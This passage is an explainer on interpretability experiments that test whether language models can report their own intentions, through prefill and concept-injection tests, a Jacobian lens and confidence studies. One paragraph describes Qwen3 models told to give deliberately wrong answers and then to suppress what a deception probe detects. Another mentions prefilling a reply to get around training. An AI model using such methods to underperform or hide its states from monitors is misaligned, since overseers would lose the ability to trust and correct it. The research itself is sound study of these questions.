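In the maze results, the added sentence was less effective when the model was more confident. This could happen even if the model had not committed to a choice, because a preference of 95 percent takes more to reverse than one of 60 percent.

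An experiment could adapt the test proposed earlier for agents that write their own plans. One copy of the model would reason until it chose the bus over a cab and then learn of a traffic delay, while a second copy would learn of the delay before it started reasoning. If a 20-minute delay made the second copy choose the cab but the first switched only at 40 minutes, the earlier choice would seem somewhat stable. A third copy should read the first copy's arguments for the bus without having reached a conclusion itself, to test whether the arguments alone explain the difference.

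The experimenter could also check whether other parts of the plan change with the choice. Suppose the model chooses a cab and so plans a six o'clock departure, then switches to the slower bus. If it has revised its plan, it should also make the departure earlier. If only the probability of the final answer has changed, the model may recommend the bus and still tell the user to leave at six.

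## Do models know what they intended?

When a model writes "I meant to recommend the bus", it may be reporting an earlier state, guessing from what it has already written, or imitating the way people talk about themselves. To separate these possibilities, researchers change the model's hidden states and check whether its account of what it intended changes too. If such reports were reliable, researchers would have less need for probes and patching.

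### A word put in the model's mouth

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can distinguish words they meant to write from words they didn't. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced the results in October 2025, and the newest of the nine released models in the tests was Claude Opus 4.1. The main experiment has four steps:

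1. The user shows the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asks it to say immediately what word it thinks of.
2. The experimenter fills in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Researchers call this *prefilling*.
3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually says it was an accident.
4. The experimenter repeats the conversation, but adds a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model now says more often that it meant to say "bread".

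Lindsey got the vector by recording the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average state for 100 other words, so the vector comes from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread.

He used 50 sentence-word pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply disowned the word. He also ran two controls to test whether any added vector would have the same effect and whether the timing mattered.

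| Vector added | Where | Effect on how often the model disowns "bread" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | It usually does |
| "Bread" | The sentence, before the prefilled word | It does so less often |
| An unrelated word | The sentence, before the prefilled word | Less effect than the vector for "bread" |
| "Bread" | The follow-up question, after the prefilled word | No similar drop |

Lindsey plots these rates without stating them in the text, but describes the drop for Opus 4.1 as significant in a particular range of layers. Opus 4 and 4.1 had the largest drops, and many of the other models had smaller ones.

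The conversation's text is the same in every condition, so the different answers must come from the hidden states. Timing also matters, because representing "bread" while answering the question isn't enough. Lindsey concludes that the model compares its reply with what it had been predicting before the reply, and he calls those earlier predictions its "intentions".

### What is the model checking?

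This result is good evidence that the model uses earlier states, but those states may not represent an intention. The added vector may have made "bread" seem like a natural response to the sentence. When the user asks about the word, the model could detect that association in its earlier processing of the sentence and treat the word as fitting. Lindsey found that models could still copy out the sentence under the same kind of injection, so the vector hadn't replaced it altogether, but it could still have added an association with bread.

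Lindsey himself suggests a simple mechanism, in which certain attention heads measure how well a reply matches the predictions stored before it. This would help a model detect when a user has prefilled its reply to get around its training, a common trick. The mechanism would not require the model to represent that it had intended something. A prediction of the next word also isn't a plan under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which requires the planned word to come after the next one.

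When a model accepted "bread" as its own word, it also invented a reason why the word had come to mind, as steered models invented reasons for calling a tool. In one published example, the model backed away from its explanation because it was so odd. Its claim to have meant the word depended on a real hidden state but was false, because the experimenter had chosen the word.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports the reverse effect. The model wrote its own reply to a vague prompt and correctly said that nobody had prefilled it. The researchers then replaced the cached entries for the user's message with those from a more specific prompt. For example, the model might write about tennis when asked to write about any sport, and the researchers would then swap in the cache from a request for golf. After the change, the model wrongly said that its reply had been prefilled. This happened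 in all eight subject areas they tried, for at least one timing of the change in each.

Making the change after the reply was complete was enough to affect the model's answer about whether it meant what it wrote. The model therefore seems to compare the reply with the stored entries only when someone asks, rather than recording its intention as it writes. However, the replaced entries belong to the user's message, so they may represent what the user requested rather than what the model intended to write. For example, a reply about tennis would look like a mistake after a request for golf, whatever the model had planned.

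### Noticing that something is wrong

In another experiment, Lindsey told the models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept in about 20 percent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before mentioning the concept. None of the nine released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

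The vector might have made the model say "yes" only because a "yes" would let it talk about the concept. To test this, Lindsey told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials. Adding the vectors also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

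In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected state clearly affected what the model wrote, even though the model denied detecting it.

Models may also detect an injection without knowing which concept was injected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment with two large open models and found that the models' wrong guesses weren't related in meaning to the injected concept. The models named the right concept much less often if the steering stopped before they replied, so many of their correct answers may come from the steering pushing them to say the word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that detecting an injection and identifying the concept depend on different circuits in different layers.

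*Latent Introspection* (2026) gives more support to the idea that models have some access to their own states. The researchers steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first turn, so any later effect had to come through the cache. Evidence of the steering was clearest in the middle layers and weakened before the output, which suggests that written answers understate what the network detects.

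*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections, but distinguishes two explanations. The model may represent that its own state has changed, or it may only detect and report that something is irregular. In the second case, a model could deny intending "bread" because the word is out of place, without any record of what it would have said instead. Detecting irregularity can't fully explain the prefill results, because an unrelated vector also disturbs the network but has less effect than the matching one. The model must be using some information about which word was represented earlier.

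### Thinking of one thing while writing another

If a model could hold a thought in mind on request, it might also be able to keep a plan to itself while writing about something else. Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and in other runs told them not to think about it. He then measured how closely each hidden state $x$ along the sentence pointed in the same direction as the vector $v$ for "aquariums":

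$$\cos(x,v)=\frac{x\cdot v}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In every model, the average similarity was higher when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Most models still represented the word somewhat more than usual when told not to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction.

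A later replication found the same difference in 14 open models with between 270 million and 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. A model with 270 million parameters seems unlikely to be monitoring its own thoughts. A simpler explanation, which Lindsey also proposes, is that "think about" marks the word as important, so later positions attend to it more. The network would then only have to carry forward a word that is already in the prompt.

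The replication also tested whether models could use this ability to hide deception. The researchers told two Qwen3 models to answer certain questions wrongly on purpose, and used a probe to detect deception in their hidden states. They then told the models about the probe and asked them to suppress whatever it was detecting. The models still gave deliberately wrong answers about nine times out of ten, but the probe was no less likely to flag them. A model's ability to represent "aquariums" more or less strongly is therefore weak evidence that it can deliberately control its hidden states in general.

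The representation of "aquariums" in Opus 4.1 also isn't evidence of a latent plan, because it fades to its usual level by the last layer and has effectively no influence on the copied sentence.

### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for unspoken content that does affect the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, they introduce a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer $l$ of a network with $L$ layers, they calculate

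$$J_l=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_j^L}{\partial x_i^l}\right],\qquad j\ge i$$

The fraction describes how a small change in the hidden state at position $i$ would alter the final layer's state at that position or a later one. The researchers average this over many positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_l$ and applying the network's usual output step gives a score for every token. A high score means that states like this one tend to make the model output that token, now or later.

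Most of their tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they asked the model to focus on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". When they asked it to work out $3^2-2$ while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The prompt contained neither the fruit's name nor the results of the calculation, so the network must have done more than carry a word forward from the prompt. But mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so this isn't precise control.

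In one example, the model completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped the directions for "fight" and "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme to suit the new ending, as backward planning requires. But it changed only that one earlier word, and the researchers applied it at every position, so the result doesn't show that the model relied on the "fight" it had represented at the start of the line.

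Something closer to a choice of strategy appeared in a simple game with two options, A and B. The model had previously chosen A, and the prompt said the latest outcome made it either happy or sad. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" when the outcome was happy and "switch" when it was sad. Swapping the model's internal directions for these words reversed its choice. The model had seen the whole task by then and answered with the next token, so this is an unwritten strategy but not a commitment kept over time.

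### Reporting one state while acting on another

The lens also helps explain why a model's account of itself could be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation. Yet when they asked the model to think of something in a category and swapped this part for another item's, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with only 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

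Some of this follows from how the researchers built the lens, which picks out directions that tend to make the model say things. More surprisingly, some of the model's writing doesn't depend on these directions. In one test, the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model said French when asked to name the language, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so.

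Line lengths gave a similar result. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, though the lens showed no numbers. Replacing a line count in the forties with one in the sixties did not affect where it broke them. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

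In these cases, one state determined what the model said about the text, and a different state determined how it continued the text. Similarly, a model might plan a rhyme using states that it can't describe, and use other states to answer a question about its plan.

### Confidence as a sign of commitment

A model's stated confidence may tell us something about its intentions, even though it is supposed to be about whether an answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Only later did he show them their answers and ask whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". He then compared how well confidence predicted this decision with how well it predicted whether the answer was correct:

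$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{decision}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The gap between the two AUCs averaged 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. AUCs of 0.75 and 0.59, for example, would give a gap of that size. When confidence was calculated from the model's answer probabilities, the average gap was close to zero.

Part of this gap could be automatic. If a model answers whenever its confidence is above some threshold, its confidence will predict that decision very well, even if it only roughly tracks correctness. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could predict. In the models that didn't reason first, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

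*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, an earlier paper from 2026, is consistent with this result. It found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than calibrated answer probabilities did, but still added information about when a model would decline to answer.

Stated confidence could still be a belief about correctness. Someone who overrates their memory for dates will say they are sure of a wrong date and stand by it. Their confidence predicts their behaviour better than it predicts the truth, but it is still a sincere estimate. Models may consistently make the same kind of mistake.

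In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the hidden state immediately after the answer predicted the model's later decision about whether to give that answer (AUC about 0.94) much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct (about 0.66). This state is better described as a leaning to stand by the answer than as a decision, because the model hadn't yet been asked whether to give it. Steering the model along a direction related to stated confidence also changed its later decisions, so the leaning seems to have some influence on them.

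### Claiming a choice and then denying it

It is easier to establish that a model tends to stand by its written answer than that it has made a choice it says it is keeping secret. The number and hangman games suggest that when a model writes that it has thought of a number but, when questioned, says it has none in mind, the denial is usually closer to the truth.

However, a model's denial can be accurate without being based on its hidden states. Lindsey requires a self-report to be *grounded* as well as accurate, meaning that a different state would have produced a different report. A model may correctly describe itself as a neural network only because training taught it to. Similarly, it may deny holding a secret number because it has learned that language models don't hold them, and it might do so even if it did hold one.

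The lens experiments suggest how to test for grounding. Gurnee and colleagues injected no thought but made the model begin its reply by claiming to have detected one. The model's most likely choice for the thought was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the user's message. When they added the direction for "lightning" to the user's message, the model named lightning only at the right point in its reply. It also named the added concept in most trials with other concepts.

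A model can therefore sometimes read back an unspoken word from an earlier position. This makes it more likely that models fail the number game because they never choose a number, rather than because they can't retrieve one. The evidence is limited, because lens directions are selected for making the model say particular words, and the model may default to "elephant" in every conversation.

An experimenter could add a direction for "seven" to the model's activations while it confirms that it has thought of a number, then ask whether it really has one in mind, and finally ask which number it is. If the model usually said no without the added direction and yes with it, its denials would be grounded in its internal state. If it said no in both cases but then named seven, its denial would not be evidence about what it held.

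The same approach could test a plan that the model formed by itself. After a model writes a couplet ending in "rabbit", the experimenter could ask whether it had that word in mind when it began the line. The experimenter would then ask the same question in a second copy of the conversation, after removing the "rabbit" features from the cached entry for the line break. The couplet would be identical in both copies, so a model that answered only by rereading its poem would give the same answer in both.
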